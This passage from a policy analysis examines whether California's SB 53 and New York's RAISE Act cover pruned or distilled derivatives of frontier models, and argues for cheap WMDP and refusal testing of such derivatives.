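California's SB 53 covers only the largest training runs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 140 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B and nearly three times that used for Llama 3.1 405B. The total includes the original training run and any later modifications the developer makes to an earlier model.

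On a plain reading, the law places no duties on an outside company that downloads a frontier model and prunes it with little compute, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. This would hold even if the pruned model's total included the operations used to train its source, which is one possible reading of the law.

A frontier developer that prunes its own model may have to publish a new report if the result is a "substantially modified version". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report. They also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which gives them considerable discretion over pruned versions.

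New York came closer to regulating derived models directly. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

The legislature then amended the law to drop both distillation and the dollar threshold for frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's on compute and on who counts as a frontier developer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes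 effect on 1 January 2027.

The lost clause would have covered few models like Nvidia's. At $3 per GPU-hour, the $5 million threshold pays for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 270 times what Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B used. The clause might have applied to a long distillation run on the scale of Llama 3.2 if the teacher had been a frontier model. A university group or small company could have pruned a frontier model for far less than the threshold.

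### What the licences require

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence lets developers prune and redistribute the model. They must include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama", and follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The European Commission says that a licence that limits user numbers isn't free and open-source, so Llama's wouldn't qualify for the AI Act's exemptions for open models.

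OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which requires less. Anyone who distributes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Neither licence requires a developer to test a derived model for safety.

### Whether small derivatives deserve separate tests

One argument against testing a derived model separately is that its source is already public. If the source is more capable and runs on a cheap graphics card once quantized, defenders would learn little from a bad result for the derivative, and withdrawing the derivative would leave the source in circulation. A full assessment with expert evaluators or laboratory trials could also cost far more than the roughly $18,000 of compute used to make Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

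Supporters of separate testing can point out that the source model's developer doesn't know what text, teachers or reinforcement learning someone else will add. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harm. A test at each stage would at least show where a dangerous ability first appeared or a safeguard was lost. The same AGORA text of California's law states that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year.

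The compute needed for a short test is a weak reason to skip it. WMDP has 3,668 questions, and at roughly 200 tokens each, a 4.5-billion-parameter model needs about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations to process them all. An H100 would do this in less than 20 seconds at the rate assumed earlier, though loading and setting up the model would take longer. A test of refusals takes more time because the model has to generate answers, but it still needs little compute compared with the retraining.

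A sensible minimum is to run both tests on the derived model and its source under the same conditions and publish the results. If the derived model beat its source on the robust biology questions by about 4 points (roughly twice the standard error) or more, the developer would have good reason to look for the cause and commission a fuller assessment. A developer who had added specialist text, a stronger teacher or substantial reinforcement learning should commission one whatever the score, because WMDP can't measure whether a model has become better at turning its knowledge into a plan.
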